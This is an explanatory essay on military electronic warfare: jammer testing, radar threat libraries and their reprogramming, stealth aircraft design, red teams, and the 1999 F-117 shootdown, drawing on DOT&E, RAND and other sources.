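It's hard to say what the jammer achieved over Bosnia. The F/A-18s carried no equipment to record encounters with missile radars, and the data did not show whether such radars had made the jammer transmit. The jammer averaged 45.1 flight hours between serious failures, better than the required 33.3, but the Navy had changed how it counted failures. In 1992 the testers counted every fault that the jammer's built-in test reported. Over Bosnia, crews kept resetting the built-in test, and the Navy counted a fault only if the warning would not clear.

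The average would have been 31.1 hours by the 1992 method, just below the requirement. The new method therefore removed about 31 per cent of the failures. Navy officials said this was normal practice in the fleet, and that mechanics could not reproduce some of the faults on the ground. They may have been right that many warnings were false alarms. But a pilot who can't trust the warning doesn't know whether the jammer is working, and crews kept flying whether it was or not.

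Some in the Navy wanted to consider restarting production of the jammer for older aircraft. The testers and GAO thought the new evidence was too limited to support that. The Pentagon largely agreed, but maintained that the jammer was effective against the threats that had prompted its deployment and reliable enough for that job.

Both positions are reasonable because they concern different decisions. A buyer needs to know whether a new jammer is better than the old one against many threats, while a squadron commander in Bosnia needed to know whether it was better than no jammer against one missile. The 1992 tests helped with both decisions because they gave results for individual missiles as well as an overall verdict.

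GAO's criticism of early production still seems right. Requiring a jammer to pass its tests before production starts would have saved most of the $547.9 million. It would also have left the Navy with no stored jammers in 1995, but their use then was lucky and hardly justifies buying equipment before it works. Congress later paid $47.9 million for 36 more jammers for three F/A-18 squadrons, but said this did not commit it to a wider restart.

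### Too few modern radars for the F-35

The next large dispute was about the test ranges. In February 2012 DOT&E warned that they lacked realistic copies of modern air-defence radars, which the F-35 stealth fighter and other aircraft needed for testing. It estimated that fixing this and related problems would cost about $495 million over six years. The Pentagon provided nearly that much, mainly for ground emitters, but also for better laboratories, including the one that prepares the F-35's threat files.

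The programme planned to have 16 open-loop emitters in time for the F-35's main operational tests, then due in 2018. Mobile closed-loop emitters were scheduled to arrive too late, but DOT&E considered the open-loop design adequate for these tests. By late 2018 contractors had delivered open-loop emitters and range staff were connecting them, according to DOT&E's *T&E Resources*. Delivery of the closed-loop systems had slipped to spring 2020.

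A few emitters still could not reproduce the dense defences of a major opponent, so the tests also needed a simulator in which pilots could fly against many threats at once. In 2015 the F-35 programme stopped paying Lockheed Martin to develop one and gave the job to the Navy. DOT&E was convinced the Navy would not finish in time and recommended spending much of the money on the ranges instead.

It was right about the schedule, as the Navy's Joint Simulation Environment was not ready until 2023 and the F-35 could not complete its operational tests until September of that year. But DOT&E later credited the simulator with allowing scenarios that were impossible in the open air. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, when the services already had hundreds of F-35s.

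Since then the aircraft's software has moved ahead of the simulator. DOT&E (2024) reports that testers evaluated two upgrades in 2021 and 2022 against the same range threats as before, without the simulator, which had not been accredited for the new software. *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), gives a plan to accredit the simulator for the next version early in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. A second site in Nevada would follow by September 2027. After a further release, the programme had only one more simulated version of the aircraft under contract, which DOT&E called unacceptable. DOT&E also expected there to be too few suitably equipped F-35s for tests in realistic formations.

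In the same annual report, DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for still more radar emitters at the ranges, of more kinds, and for upgrades to those bought after the 2012 warning. Threat models are also in short supply. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two that the intelligence agencies had validated.

### What an opponent can learn from a test

Even with more emitters, tests would not be completely realistic, because ranges also limit what jammers may transmit, most often to prevent interference. DOT&E's 2015 review described strict limits on where and when Army tests could use jamming, and at what frequency and power, to protect airliners and nearby towns. Testers could not realistically jam communications satellites at all.

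Secrecy is another reason. Anyone with a suitable receiver on a satellite, a ship or a nearby hill may be able to record a signal that a jammer transmits outdoors. An opponent could use the recording to work out the jammer's frequencies and methods, and start developing a counter-countermeasure before the jammer is used in combat. A radar that switched to its reserved wartime frequencies outdoors would reveal them in the same way. For similar reasons, the 2015 review treated foreign investment near test ranges as a possible way to collect data.

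Engineers try their most sensitive techniques indoors, in an anechoic chamber (a shielded room with walls that absorb radio waves) or in a computer simulation. The latest DOT&E review recommends the Joint Simulation Environment for tests that cannot be run on the major ranges for security or technical reasons. But indoor results depend more heavily on signal generators and threat models, and on the intelligence behind them. An air force's most sensitive techniques may therefore be the ones it has tested least realistically.

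Range limits of all kinds can leave testers unsure how well a system will perform in combat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared 'Effective,' But Full Extent of Capabilities in Combat* reports that DOT&E found the F-15's new electronic warfare system effective "in the environment in which it was tested", but that its full capability in modern combat was unknown because the ranges could not test it.

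## Threat libraries and the reprogramming of fielded equipment

When North Vietnamese missile radars moved to a lower frequency in 1967, American technicians had to retune their jamming pods. On a modern aircraft, much of that work consists of updating the threat library, a data file that the warning receiver and jammer use to recognise a radar and choose a response. Militaries call this reprogramming.

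A jammer can do well on a test range and still fail in combat if the enemy has changed its signals since the test. An air force therefore needs people who keep collecting signals and issuing updates for as long as it uses the jammer.

### What a library entry holds

Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023), in *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, compare identifying a radar to a memory game. The receiver scans the radio bands for bursts of power, reduces them to a few numbers and looks for an entry with similar numbers. Operators once did this by hand with printed tables. A simple entry has five parts:

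- The frequency, usually a range, because many radars can retune.
- The pulse width, which is how long each pulse lasts.
- The pulse repetition interval, the time from the start of one pulse to the start of the next.
- The scan pattern. A rotating radar reaches the receiver as a burst each time its beam sweeps past, while a radar that has locked on to the aircraft keeps its beam there.
- The associated weapon, which tells the crew what the radar might fire at them and from how far away.

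The receiver can measure everything on this list except the weapon, so analysts have to use other intelligence to learn which missile or gun goes with which radar. The file can also specify how the jammer should respond.

If a signal's measured properties clearly match an entry in the threat library, the receiver identifies the radar. If they match only partly or not at all, it records the signal for analysts to study. Early receivers measured only a few properties, while modern ones may measure hundreds.

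A library also has to describe harmless radars, or the receiver could misidentify them as threats. The U.S. Air Force's *Electronic Warfare (EW) Integrated Reprogramming* (2017), the instruction that governs the work, sorts the data by colour: red for adversaries, grey for other foreign militaries, blue for American forces and white for commercial systems. American equipment sold abroad has its own category, "blue gone gray". An entry for such a radar can identify the model but not whether its operators are friendly or hostile.

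### Two radars that look alike

Matching is difficult when different radars emit similar signals. Suppose a missile radar and an airport radar use the same frequencies and pulse width, but the missile radar's pulses are 1,000 microseconds apart on average and the airport radar's are 1,060. Individual sets differ slightly and receivers make small errors, so the measured intervals for each type follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 microseconds. The library labels a signal as a missile radar if its pulse interval is within a chosen tolerance of 1,000 microseconds.

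A tolerance of 50 microseconds accepts any value from 950 to 1,050 microseconds. Those limits are 2.5 standard deviations either side of the missile radar's average, so the receiver recognises 98.8 per cent of missile radars. But the upper limit is half a standard deviation below the airport radar's average, so 30.9 per cent of airport radars also set off the warning.

| Tolerance (microseconds) | Missile radars missed | Airport radars that set off the warning |
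|---:|---:|---:|
| ±50 | 1.2% | 30.9% |
| ±40 | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| ±30 | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| ±20 | 31.7% | 2.3% |

Tightening the match reduces false alarms but misses more threats. The best compromise depends partly on how common each type of radar is. If a crew meets 50 airport radars for every missile radar, the widest tolerance produces about 16 false warnings for each real one, and the crew may soon ignore every warning. The narrowest produces fewer than two but misses nearly a third of the missile radars.

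Measuring a second property of the signal can help more than adjusting the tolerance. Suppose the airport radar rotates every four seconds, while the missile radar keeps its beam on the aircraft. A check of the scan pattern might reject 95 per cent of airport radars and wrongly reject 2 per cent of missile radars. If the two measurements err independently, combining this check with the widest tolerance cuts false alarms to 1.5 per cent and misses 3.2 per cent of threats. But the receiver has to wait at least four seconds to see whether the beam comes round again, and the crew may have little time to react.

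### From an intercepted signal to an updated aircraft

The Air Force divides reprogramming into four steps: detecting a change in a signal, determining its impact, reprogramming the equipment and getting the change to units. The 2017 instruction assigns each step to particular organisations. Some of those organisations have since changed their names or moved into the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which the Air Force activated in 2021.

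Reconnaissance aircraft and other sensors collect the signals. The National Security Agency and the armed services' intelligence centres analyse them, and the results go into a shared database hosted by the National Air and Space Intelligence Center in Ohio. A centre under the Defense Intelligence Agency manages the programme. The 453rd Electronic Warfare Squadron in Texas uses computer models to compare new intercepts with known signals and flag the differences. Aircrews can also start the process by describing odd equipment behaviour in their post-mission reports.

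Engineers at a reprogramming centre then work out whether the change affects a particular receiver or jammer. They may recommend new data, new hardware, different tactics or no action. They also send units a message that describes the problem and suggests what to do in the meantime, so pilots can learn of a weakness before anyone has fixed it.

In 2017 the 53rd Electronic Warfare Group in Florida wrote and tested the data for combat aircraft. A detachment in Georgia did the same for special operations and most transport aircraft. These centres test changes in a laboratory and, if necessary, in flight. In an emergency they may release new data before checking that it works with the ground crews' loading and test equipment.

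The operations staff of a major command, or the staff running the air campaign, decide whether units may use the update. Their message is "authorization, not direction", so the unit's commander decides whether to load the update. Maintenance crews install it, and the unit reports back within 72 hours of finishing. Some aircraft that need a working fix may therefore go without it for some time.

All the centres draw on the same database, but they cannot send every aircraft the same file. Different receivers measure different properties, so one new radar signal may require many separate updates.

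The U.S. Air Force's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (1994), an earlier version of the instruction, required an annual worldwide exercise in which participants recorded the time between the main steps. This was sensible because practising the whole process can reveal delays that no single unit would notice.

### Signals kept back for war

Analysts can record a signal only if the enemy transmits it. Armed forces therefore give some radars reserve modes, settings that operators avoid using in peacetime so that nobody can record their signals.

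Suppose the missile radar in the invented example has a reserve mode with pulses 1,300 microseconds apart. The library would not detect this mode at any of the tolerances in the table. Widening the tolerance to 340 microseconds would allow it to recognise about 98 per cent of the radars in this mode, but it would also accept nearly every airport radar. The library needs a new entry, which nobody can write from peacetime recordings.

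Changing a radar's signals used to mean replacing circuit boards. According to Bronk, many of the most important Russian and Chinese radars now need only a USB connection, and their operators change the signals regularly. An aircraft's threat library can therefore go out of date even if it was complete at takeoff.

Twelve American F-35s arrived in Germany eight days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and began mapping air defences from NATO airspace. Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023) reports that a jet failed to identify an SA-20, a Russian surface-to-air missile system, although Colonel Craig Andrle, the wing's commander, already knew from intelligence that it was there. Andrle thought it might be in a reserve mode that the Americans had not seen. The F-35 flagged the signal, and specialists updated the data and loaded it back into the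 aircraft.

The episode ended well because the F-35 had recorded a good signal, other intelligence had identified its source, and the crews were not at war with Russia. In combat, they might have first encountered the new signal from a missile site that nobody had located.

Intelligence staff can try to predict reserve modes. The 1994 instruction assigned this job to the Air Force's national intelligence centre and required it to enter its predictions in the database. Prediction is easier when the hardware limits what a radar can transmit, and captured equipment would help because analysts could examine those limits. Prediction is much harder with radars that generate their signals in software. Like threat libraries, catalogues of attacks on AI models consist largely of methods that somebody has already seen.

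Reserve modes have drawbacks for their owners too. Crews get less practice with them, and the enemy can record them once they come into use, so a reserve mode, like Window, is most valuable the first time it is used.

### Where the time goes

Vedula and colleagues interviewed the people who did each part of the Air Force's reprogramming in 2021 and asked how long it took. The estimates below are for mission data, the files that contain the threat library.

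| Step | Best case | Typical | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyse it | An hour or less | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Store and share the results | Minutes | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Work out how to identify the radar | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Write the new data | Within a week | 6 months | Never, if intelligence is missing |
| Load it on the aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

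These figures are recollections rather than measurements, and the typical cases include routine updates that nobody was hurrying to finish. They still suggest where faster methods would help. A typical update takes about seven months after collection, and loading takes three days of that, so instant loading would save less than 2 per cent of the time. It would matter more in an emergency, when the whole process might take two weeks, including two days for loading.

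The Air Force's 2017 instruction sets targets of 24 hours for releasing emergency changes and 72 hours for getting urgent ones to units, but both periods start only after someone confirms that a change is needed. Emergency updates can also skip much of the intelligence work if analysts already know the radar from another part of the world. Even so, the experts RAND interviewed thought that a non-routine update for one known threat took weeks or months at best.

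Vedula and colleagues found that much of the delay came from the number of steps done by hand. Automating one step would only lengthen the queue at the next. The Air Force also had too few specialists and test computers, and some intelligence took months to enter the database. Units received a general notice that new data was available and had to work out for themselves whether it applied to them.

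Another cause was that much useful data never reached the analysts. Modern fighters record radar signals on ordinary missions, and Bronk thinks these recordings may be especially valuable because enemy operators are more careful around known intelligence aircraft. But some aircraft couldn't store the recordings, and some manufacturers controlled access to them. Rules on classification and on the separate roles of combat and intelligence units also restricted sharing.

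Flight software, the program that runs the equipment, takes much longer to change than the mission data it uses. The experts estimated that testing alone takes six months to two years. Programmers therefore sometimes put workarounds in the mission data to make the old program do something new. This is quick, but the workarounds can conflict with later versions of the program.

Delays to the F-35's flight software show why it is tempting to release updates sooner. DOT&E records that one version first flew in December 2021 and was due to reach units in March 2023. By the end of September 2025 it still had not reached them, and it had needed at least 13 iterations instead of the planned three. Faults were part of the reason. In fiscal 2025 testers filed 17 reports of faults, many of them in functions that had worked in earlier versions, and pilots would have had to fly with those faults if the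 software had been released sooner.

### From weeks to hours

The F-35 depends heavily on mission data. It uses its sensors and radar to find enemy transmitters and jam them, and The Aviationist's *F-35 Tested with AI-Enhanced Combat Identification Capability* (2026) lists false targets among the techniques attributed to the aircraft. The F-35 also needs vastly more data than older fighters. Vedula and colleagues judged that, as a result, its fastest possible software update would be little faster than a typical one.

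The Air Force has since tried to speed up several parts of the process. Trimble, in *Rapid Electronic Warfare Update System Set For F-35 Test*, describes a planned system that could deliver F-35 updates within hours of detecting a new signal, instead of days or weeks. Losey (2024), in *US Air Force says it’s on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*, reports that Colonel Josh Koslov, who then led the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, aimed to update any system within three hours. Koslov had once called this goal a "moonshot", but said more than half of the wing's 70 systems already met it.

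It isn't clear what the three hours cover. If they cover only writing and sending the data, the claim is consistent with RAND's much longer estimates from three years earlier. If they cover everything from the first intercept to updating the aircraft, the claim describes a very large improvement on those estimates.

Other projects deal with the last step, loading the update onto the aircraft. Air Force Reserve Command's *F-16 receives in-flight software update during recent flight test* describes a 2021 test in which an F-16 received new mission data while flying over Nevada. The commander of the test squadron, quoted in TWZ's *Electronic Warfare System On Air Force F-16 Gets Capability Update In Flight*, believed that no fighter had gained a new capability in flight before. The test showed that an aircraft can receive an update without landing, though this was not routine practice.

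Another approach is to keep electronic warfare software separate from the programs that keep the aircraft flying safely, so that engineers can change one without retesting everything. Major Cameron Jones, an F-22 test pilot, told Air Force Reserve Command that a project of this kind allowed changes in hours instead of months. RAND recommended the same separation. Separating the software seems more promising than cutting tests because it reduces the number of things a change can break.

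The Royal Air Force has concentrated on analysis. Bronk reports that simple AI tools made its analysis of large datasets from one of its aircraft more than 21,000 per cent faster, which would cut a week's computing to about 48 minutes. But a person still has to decide which radar sent an unfamiliar signal, and somebody else has to turn the answer into mission data. RAND's interviewees expected automation to make the existing process at most about ten times faster, cutting months to days.

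### How fast do the two sides adapt in Ukraine?

Russia and Ukraine have changed their drones, jammers and radio links continually since 2022, but much of what people say about the speed of this adaptation is impressionistic. Bronk, who spoke to Ukrainian technical experts in July 2023, writes that Ukraine and its partners have broadly kept pace with Russian changes by attaching specialists to fairly junior units, where the specialists regularly reprogram drones and electronic warfare equipment. In 2025 he described the pace as still accelerating, but he doesn't say how long the changes take.

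It is also hard to tell how long reprogramming took in the F-35 episode of 2022. The aircraft were in Europe from mid-February to early May. If the new data reached them before they left, the whole cycle took less than twelve weeks, but how much less is unclear.

| Time quoted | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 24 to 72 hours | Emergency and urgent data changes, after confirmation | Official target, 2017 |
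| Weeks or months | Data update for one known threat, at best | RAND interviews, 2021 |
| Three hours or less | More than half of 70 US systems | Commander's statement, 2024 |
| Less than twelve weeks | F-35 data for a new SA-20 signal | Inferred from deployment dates, 2022 |
| No figure | Ukrainian drones and jammers | Interviews, 2023 |
| More than 45 months | One F-35 flight software version, from first test flight | Dated test records |

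Only the last figure measures the time between recorded events, and it concerns neither mission data nor Ukraine. Measuring adaptation properly requires knowing when the enemy's new signal first appeared, when somebody noticed it, and when most units had a working answer. Without these dates, an army can't tell whether it is adapting faster than before. Historians have some of them for earlier wars, including those for the German answer to Window and for the first Wild Weasels.

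The Ukrainian method is also less centralised than the American one. Koslov wants units to send their data to large centres, because an improvement is of limited use if only one part of the force receives it. Ukraine puts some of its programmers near the front, where they can hear about failures and try fixes sooner. Local experiments are easier to justify on cheap drones than on fighters, where a bad update can kill the pilot. But local teams may solve the same problem several times, or leave neighbouring units with the old settings. A sensible division of work would let local teams make temporary fixes while a central organisation checks and distributes the best ones.

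### Jammers that learn during a mission

Even a three-hour update is too slow if a radar changes its signal every few minutes. Radars that generate signals in software can switch between signals that nobody has recorded, so Vedula and colleagues argue that aircraft will have to respond in seconds to minutes. A process that sends data to a distant centre and waits for people to analyse it is unlikely to be that fast.

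The two proposed remedies are adaptive and cognitive systems. An adaptive system follows complex instructions that engineers wrote in advance, such as trying a set of approved jamming techniques in order. A cognitive system uses machine learning to identify an unfamiliar signal and work out its own response. Adaptive systems would come first, and centres on the ground would still maintain libraries and develop the learning algorithms.

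The case for learning is strongest when the alternative to an imperfect response is no response. A receiver with no matching entry can at best alert the crew to an unknown signal. A system that detects a resemblance to known missile radars might give them enough time to turn away, even if it is sometimes wrong.

Testing a learning jammer is difficult because its behaviour depends on the signals it meets. Engineers can test a fixed data file before distributing it to aircraft, but they can test a learning jammer only on a sample of signals, and the unfamiliar signals it is meant to handle are the hardest to include. The jammer also can't observe the enemy's radar display, so it has to infer whether a technique worked from what the radar does next. An enemy who understood this could pretend that a useless technique was working, which would be a form of data poisoning.

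Bronk also objects that a jammer that invents signals would fill the air with unknown ones. Allied aircraft recognise friendly signals from their own libraries, and may treat unknown signals as hostile. The jammer would also interfere with friendly sensors and make new enemy signals harder to pick out. Bronk thinks developers must solve this before air forces can use such jammers on any scale. Limiting the jammer to signals that allies have agreed on beforehand might solve it, but would also limit what the jammer could learn to do.

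Identification is an easier place to start, because a wrong label does not transmit anything. In Project Overwatch, a test Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in February, an AI model on an F-35 produced its own identification of a contact and showed it on the pilot's display. The pilot could still compare the model's answer with other information, which makes errors less dangerous at first, although pilots may stop checking if the model is usually right. TWZ's *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* says automated tools reportedly let engineers finish reprogramming within minutes, though nobody has said how long it took to get the data from the aircraft and back.

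### Who writes the libraries for NATO

Most European air forces cannot maintain a full threat library on their own. According to Bronk, the United States provides the vast majority of NATO's capacity to collect and analyse radar signals, and has the alliance's most complete and current libraries. Many allies use those libraries directly or receive finished mission data for their American aircraft. Buyers outside NATO can also depend on the United States for updates. Losey (2023) reports, in *US quickly updated Israeli F-35s after Hamas attack, officials say*, that American officials said they had quickly updated Israel's F-35s after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023.

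A few European countries can do more of the work themselves. France and Sweden write mission data for their own fighters, the Rafale and the Gripen. Germany and Italy have small, skilled teams. Britain analyses signals at RAF Waddington, prepares data for its Typhoon fighters at RAF Coningsby, and shares an F-35 reprogramming laboratory with Australia and Canada. Norway, Italy and the Netherlands also have some ability to reprogram the F-35.

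Depending on the United States is risky because American staff may be busy with a war in Asia, or the US government may decide not to help. But Bronk doubts that most small countries would do better alone. They would have to find scarce specialists, collect their own signals and keep the work going between crises, and would probably end up with worse data than they get now. He recommends that European countries share the work and specialise. Different secrecy rules make this harder, since an ally may not be allowed to see the intelligence behind the file it is loading.

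Sharing can also benefit the country that provides most of the data. Britain has three RC-135W intelligence aircraft, and its crews train and fly with the much larger American fleet. During the war in Ukraine, British crews have flown over the Black Sea when American crews lacked political permission. Bronk thinks these flights probably gave the United States recordings it could not have collected itself of Russian radars in reserve modes.

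## Stealth aircraft, their secrecy and the search for their weaknesses

Most of a stealth aircraft's protection comes from its shape, which an air force can't update the way it reprograms a jammer when the enemy's radars change. A weakness found after production has begun may therefore last as long as the aircraft does, so the United States paid people to look for ways to defeat its own stealth designs. It also kept those designs extremely secret, so few other people could criticise them.

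### From a Soviet theory to the F-117

In October 1973 Israel lost 109 aircraft in 18 days to Soviet-designed air defences. Paul Kaminski, in *Technology and the Air Force*, recalls that some Americans expected similar defences in Europe to overwhelm the US Air Force in as little as 17 days. In 1974 the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began looking for an aircraft that radar could hardly detect.

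According to *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021), the goal was a tenfold cut in the distance at which Soviet radars could detect an aircraft. Because a radar echo fades with the fourth power of distance, the aircraft's radar cross-section had to shrink by a factor of ten thousand.

Designers needed to calculate a shape's radar echo before building it, because they could not reach that goal by trial and error. Air & Space Magazine's *Unconventional Weapon* explains that the computers of the early 1970s could not do this calculation for anything as complicated as an aeroplane.

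Flat surfaces are the easiest to calculate. A common approximation, physical optics, treats each patch of metal that the radar illuminates as part of an endless flat sheet. The radar wave drives a current in the patch, and adding up the waves from all these currents gives the echo. For a flat panel of area A that faces the radar squarely, the cross-section is

σ = 4πA²/λ²

where λ is the wavelength. A panel of one square metre has a cross-section of about 14,000 m² at a wavelength of 3 cm, which is enormous. But the reflection is a narrow beam, roughly λ/L radians across for a panel of width L. Here that is 0.03 radians, or less than two degrees. If the designer tilts the panel well away from the radar, nearly all the energy goes somewhere else.

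Much of the remaining echo comes from the edges of the panels, where physical optics gives the wrong answer because the current differs from that on an endless sheet. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at a Soviet military radar institute, worked out a correction in the 1960s. He calculated the extra current near an edge from the exact solution for a metal wedge, then added the wave it produces to the physical-optics result. This correction can account for most of the echo from an aircraft with all its panels tilted away from the radar, but it hardly matters for an ordinary aircraft, whose direct reflections are much stronger.

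Ufimtsev published the theory openly, and a US Air Force programme translated it. According to Kaminski, Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at Lockheed, came across it in April 1975. Westwick writes that the engineers at Lockheed's rival Northrop most clearly saw it as a breakthrough. DARPA explains that Lockheed designed an aircraft made of facets because Echo 1, the company's program for predicting radar echoes, could handle only flat surfaces.

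Lockheed won the contest in April 1976 and built two small demonstrators under the code name Have Blue. The first flew on 1 December 1977. Kaminski describes the work as building the best possible antenna and occasionally checking whether it could fly. Both aircraft crashed, the second with one mission left in the programme, but the flights had met their other objectives.

The Air Force then had to choose between two larger versions. President Carter had just cancelled the B-1 bomber, and Strategic Air Command wanted the larger version to replace it. Two colonels, Joe Ralston and Ken Staten, found that the faceted design lost its safety margins as it was scaled up, and recommended the smaller aircraft. It became the F-117, which first flew in June 1981 and entered service in 1983.

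### What the secrecy covered

Much of the science behind stealth was public, including the theory of radar scattering and research on the computerised controls that kept the unstable aircraft in the air. The programme began at the lowest level of classification, but in 1976 the Pentagon moved it to the highest, restricting it to people with special permission. The secrets included the aircraft's exact shapes, the radar-absorbing coatings and how to make them, the measured radar echoes, the budget and, for some years, the programme's existence.

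The Soviet Union learned of American stealth research by 1975 despite its secrecy, within a year of the first studies, from American trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*. But the articles didn't give figures reliable enough for Soviet planners to design a defence around. Westwick found that published estimates of the radar cross-section of the B-2, Northrop's later stealth bomber, ran from 5 m² down to a millionth of a square metre. Detection range varies with the fourth root of the cross-section, so a radar that could detect the B-2 at 100 km on the highest estimate would detect it at only about 2 km on the lowest.

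Secrecy therefore protected the details of stealth much better than the idea. The aircraft were also hard to manufacture, so another country with the blueprints would still have had to learn how to build them. Some of the coatings changed with temperature and humidity, and Lockheed's engineers could build the aircraft only by working closely with the people on the shop floor.

### The Air Force's red team

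Kaminski took over the Air Force's small stealth office in 1981. Secrecy had spared the programme a good deal of interference, but it had also kept away people who might have noticed a Soviet response that the designers had missed. One of his first decisions was to spend about 1 per cent of the budget on a red team, which studied how an enemy could use existing defences against stealth and what new ones it might build.

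The team presumably had good access to the designs, because the stealth office funded it. But the office was responsible for the aircraft's success, so the red team was less independent than it would have been with an outside sponsor. Kaminski credits the team with every idea the United States later developed further in its counterstealth programme. This is high praise, but it comes from the person who set up the team, and it concerns defences against stealth rather than changes to the F-117.

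The arrangement seems to have lasted. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) describes an Air Force red team in the directorate that had succeeded Kaminski's office. By then the team covered the whole service and could carry out its own field tests. It considered what was technically possible as well as what intelligence agencies had observed, and listed independence from project offices among the conditions for success. It judged a project successful if the data changed a development plan or a purchase. The Board gives the example of an unnamed system for which the Air Force limited early production and later bought an improved version.

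Another outside review had a clearer effect on design. Shortly before the change of administration in 1981, the Pentagon convened a Defense Science Board task force because so few people had been able to examine the stealth work. The task force supported the programme but thought the requirements for the new bomber were too narrow, because the aircraft would serve for decades but was being designed to fly only at high altitude. The Pentagon added low-level flight to the requirements, and both bidders revised their designs. Northrop won with the B-2. It then found through computer analysis that gusts at low altitude could damage the aircraft, and redesigned the trailing edge of the wing in 1983.

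### Testing from outside at Lincoln Laboratory

In the late 1970s, DARPA also asked MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre that did not build aircraft, to assess how well small, low-flying American cruise missiles could get through Soviet defences. The Air Force took over as sponsor in the 1980s, and the work became the Air Vehicle Survivability Evaluation programme. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Systems and Analysis*, the laboratory has provided the Air Force with such assessments for more than 40 years.

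Upton and Thurman, in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Cruise Missiles*, describe the data the staff used to predict whether an aircraft would survive. Manufacturers supplied measurements of their aircraft's echoes through the government, and intelligence agencies supplied what they knew of Soviet radars. The staff added their own measurements of how terrain affects radar signals, then checked their predictions in flight.

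A radar looking for a low aircraft also receives echoes from the ground, so engineers took radars to 42 sites and measured these echoes at five frequencies. Most of the sites were on the Canadian prairies, which resemble parts of the Soviet Union. The engineers had no access to the radar of the SA-10, a modern Soviet missile system, so they experimented with an American naval radar that was very good at rejecting ground echoes.

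In 1985 they also received a radar with an antenna 150 feet wide that could imitate Soviet early-warning sets such as Spoon Rest. These sets worked at very high frequency (VHF), with wavelengths of a few metres, and the Soviet Union already had thousands of VHF radars. The panel formula shows that at a wavelength of two metres, a one-metre panel no longer produces a narrow beam that a designer can point away from the radar. The energy spreads in most directions, including back towards the radar.

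Much of the programme is classified, and Upton and Thurman name no aircraft whose design changed because of it. They do say the VHF radar provided realistic estimates of how well such radars could detect stealthy aircraft.

### Looking for ways to find American submarines

The Navy's programme is older than either of these and better documented. Missile submarines survive by staying hidden, and in the late 1960s a Pentagon task force tried to determine whether the Soviet Union could find them. McHugh writes in *The "fine print" of America's strategic insurance policy* that the task force could not answer the question because too little was known about underwater detection.

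In October 1968, John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, proposed a separate budget for the problem. Razmus reprints the memo in *SSBN Security Part 2*. Foster wanted some of the work to go to people who were not already hunting Soviet submarines, because a group that did both might neglect one of them.

The Navy put the office that developed its submarine missiles in charge of the research programme and chose the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University to lead the research. The laboratory had never worked on antisubmarine warfare, so it was independent of the submarine hunters. It was hardly independent of the missile programme, because it had helped develop the Polaris missile and knew the submarines well. Management of the research programme moved to the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations in 1983. The Defense Science Board attributes the research programme's long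 life partly to stable funding, full access to technical details, and a senior official outside the submarine programme who could act on its findings.

Holmboe and Seymour report in *APL's Submarine Security Program* that the laboratory's instructions were to follow the laws of physics rather than intelligence reports, with little regard for cost. Its engineers considered everything a submarine does to the sea around it, including noise, wakes, magnetic disturbances and light from disturbed plankton. They compared the signal from each effect with the natural background and tested the promising ones at sea with a real submarine. Some investigations took ten years or more. If an effect was a threat, the engineers developed a countermeasure or new tactics.

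The programme found that only some of the suspected weaknesses were real. Razmus reports that the underwater waves a submarine makes do not produce a detectable heat trace at the surface. But measurements of how well radar could detect a submarine's floating wire antenna led the Navy to change how crews used it. By 1992 several submarines were also testing a new receiver for detecting enemy sonar. These changes were to equipment and tactics rather than hulls, but Johns Hopkins APL's *Submarine Survivability Program* claims that the laboratory's later programme for attack submarines influenced the design of the next generation.

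Foster's separation ended in the 1980s, when the laboratory also began working on antisubmarine surveillance. The Navy's submarine hunters used what the laboratory had learned about finding American submarines. It would have been wasteful to withhold those findings, but sharing them created the conflict Foster had wanted to avoid.

Intelligence analysts reconstructed every patrol and compared it with the movements of Soviet ships and aircraft. They found attempts to track the submarines, but none that succeeded, and several outside reviews failed to overturn the programme's conclusions. Although Razmus helped set up the programme and so is not a neutral source, few red teams have had their work checked so thoroughly.

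Sponsors sometimes prefer to give testers limited access. In the 1990s the US missile defence agency asked small groups of young officers and engineers to design countermeasures to its systems using ordinary tools and commercial electronics, without any classified information. Some of the countermeasures worked in flight tests, which was useful evidence of what a less advanced enemy could do. After more than a dozen such projects, the Defense Science Board still could not tell whether they had much effect on the missile defence programme.

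### The F-117 lost over Serbia

The United States lost no F-117s in the 1991 Gulf War. On 27 March 1999, the fourth night of NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a Serbian battery under Zoltan Dani shot one down near the village of Budanovci, west of Belgrade. The pilot, Lieutenant Colonel Dale Zelko, ejected, and a rescue team picked him up hours later.

The battery used the S-125M, a version of a Soviet missile system from around 1960 that NATO called the SA-3. The National Interest's *How America's F-117 Stealth Fighter Was Blown Out of the Sky* reports that the battery fired two missiles as the aircraft was returning to Italy from a bombing mission. Dani's crew had anticipated its path and switched on their high-frequency radar several times, for 20 seconds each time. The short bursts made it harder for American missiles to home in on the radar. North Vietnamese crews had dealt with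 such missiles in much the same way.

An SA-3 crew had little time to search the sky with a narrow beam, because an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers five kilometres in 20 seconds. The crew needed to know roughly where to look, and SA-3 batteries normally worked with a VHF search radar such as Spoon Rest. Suppose a stealth design cuts an aircraft's cross-section ten-thousandfold at the frequencies of a missile-guidance radar, but only a hundredfold at VHF. If each radar could detect an ordinary aircraft at 200 km, the guidance radar would detect the stealthy one at 20 km and the VHF radar would detect it at 63 km. The VHF radar is too imprecise to guide a missile, but the crew could use it to decide when to switch on the guidance radar.

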